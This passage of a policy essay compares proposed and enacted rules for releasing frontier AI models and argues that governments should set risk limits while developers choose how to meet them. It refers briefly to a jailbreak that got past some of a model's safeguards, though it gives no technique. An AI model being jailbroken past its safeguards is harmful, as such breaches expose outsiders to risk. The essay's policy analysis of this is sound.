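The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill about audits, incident reports and published information, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version is still less prescriptive than two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers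 liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

| Measure | Who decides on release | By what standard | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer | Its own published framework | The model |
| RAISE Act (New York), as enacted | The developer | Its own published framework | The model |
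| Executive order of June 2026 | The developer, after an optional government review | Classified tests of hacking ability | The model, then which partners get early access |
| Export controls of June 2026 | The commerce secretary | Risk that foreign military intelligence would use the model | Access, by nationality and then by named organisation |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, unless the regulator blocks the model | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | The model |
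| MONITOR Act | The regulator | Approval before release | The model |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer, unless the regulator blocks the model | Evaluations by officials inside the company; liability for harm | The model, and what it does to outsiders |

None of these measures is designed to set separate limits for medical advice and coding. The state laws address catastrophes, so the medical ratio of 2 in the invented example would not count under them. If a regulator can only approve or refuse a whole model, a licensing law amounts to the strictest-use rule.

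A regulator could avoid this by licensing a release plan instead of a set of weights. It could approve Fable for the public with its classifiers, approve Mythos for verified defenders, and require a new application before the company loosened either restriction. Officials did a rough version of this on 26 June, when they gave selected organisations access to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Any such law also needs enough people to run it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that compulsory review restrains companies only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It counts roughly five leading developers. If each released a model every two months and each review took 30 days, CAISI would have 30 reviews a year, with two or three under way at any time. That is manageable for a well-funded agency, and the institute suggests that government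 assessors could be faster and more independent than private ones. For now, the Trump administration is relying at least partly on external safety auditors, which its AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire.

### Who should have the last word

One argument for letting developers set the limits is that they know their own models better than governments do. Anthropic's engineers could test eight or more models against Amazon's findings within days, and they knew which of Fable's safeguards the jailbreak had reached. A developer can also make more precise choices than an official with a deadline, such as blocking one kind of request without restricting the rest of the model. A company's mistakes also affect mainly its own model, whereas a government can make the same mistake about every model at once.

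Giving officials discretion carries its own risks, as the government's action in June illustrated. Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months over military use of Claude. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the action, but the public cannot check because the process is secret. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government had arbitrarily and abruptly removed America's best models from foreign use.

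The legal basis was doubtful too. The Commerce Department used a power from a 2018 law that it had apparently never used before. The *Harvard Law Review* essay casts doubt on whether answering a person's prompt counts as exporting the model, because the person never sees its weights or code. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, yet the order covered every foreign national. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked the department for the order's legal and factual grounds.

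The main argument for letting governments set the limits is consent, since the victims of an attack would have had no say in Anthropic's decision that the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic was probably right, but it was judging its own product days after a launch, with a stock market listing ahead. The government also knows things that a developer doesn't, such as which foreign services are looking for these tools. And if a rule binds every company, a developer can no longer excuse a release by saying that a careless competitor would do it anyway.

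Anthropic accepts much of this. When it objected to the order, it also supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more sceptical. He told Nolan that the administration was creating a de facto licensing system in private.

The arguments support letting governments set the limit and developers decide how to stay within it. How much risk strangers should bear is a public question that engineers have no special claim to answer, but staying within the limit is mostly a technical problem, in which officials have no special skill. A legislature could, for example, require that independent testers complete no more than one in 100 dangerous tasks, and leave developers to choose their own classifiers, tiers and checks. The tasks could stay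 secret, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train for the test, but there is much less reason to keep the limit secret.

Governments would still need an emergency power, since a dangerous flaw may require an immediate response. The law could let officials suspend a model at once, but the suspension would end after two weeks unless they showed a court evidence that the model exceeded the published limit. Under that rule, officials would have had until 26 June to show that Fable could do something that Kimi could not.
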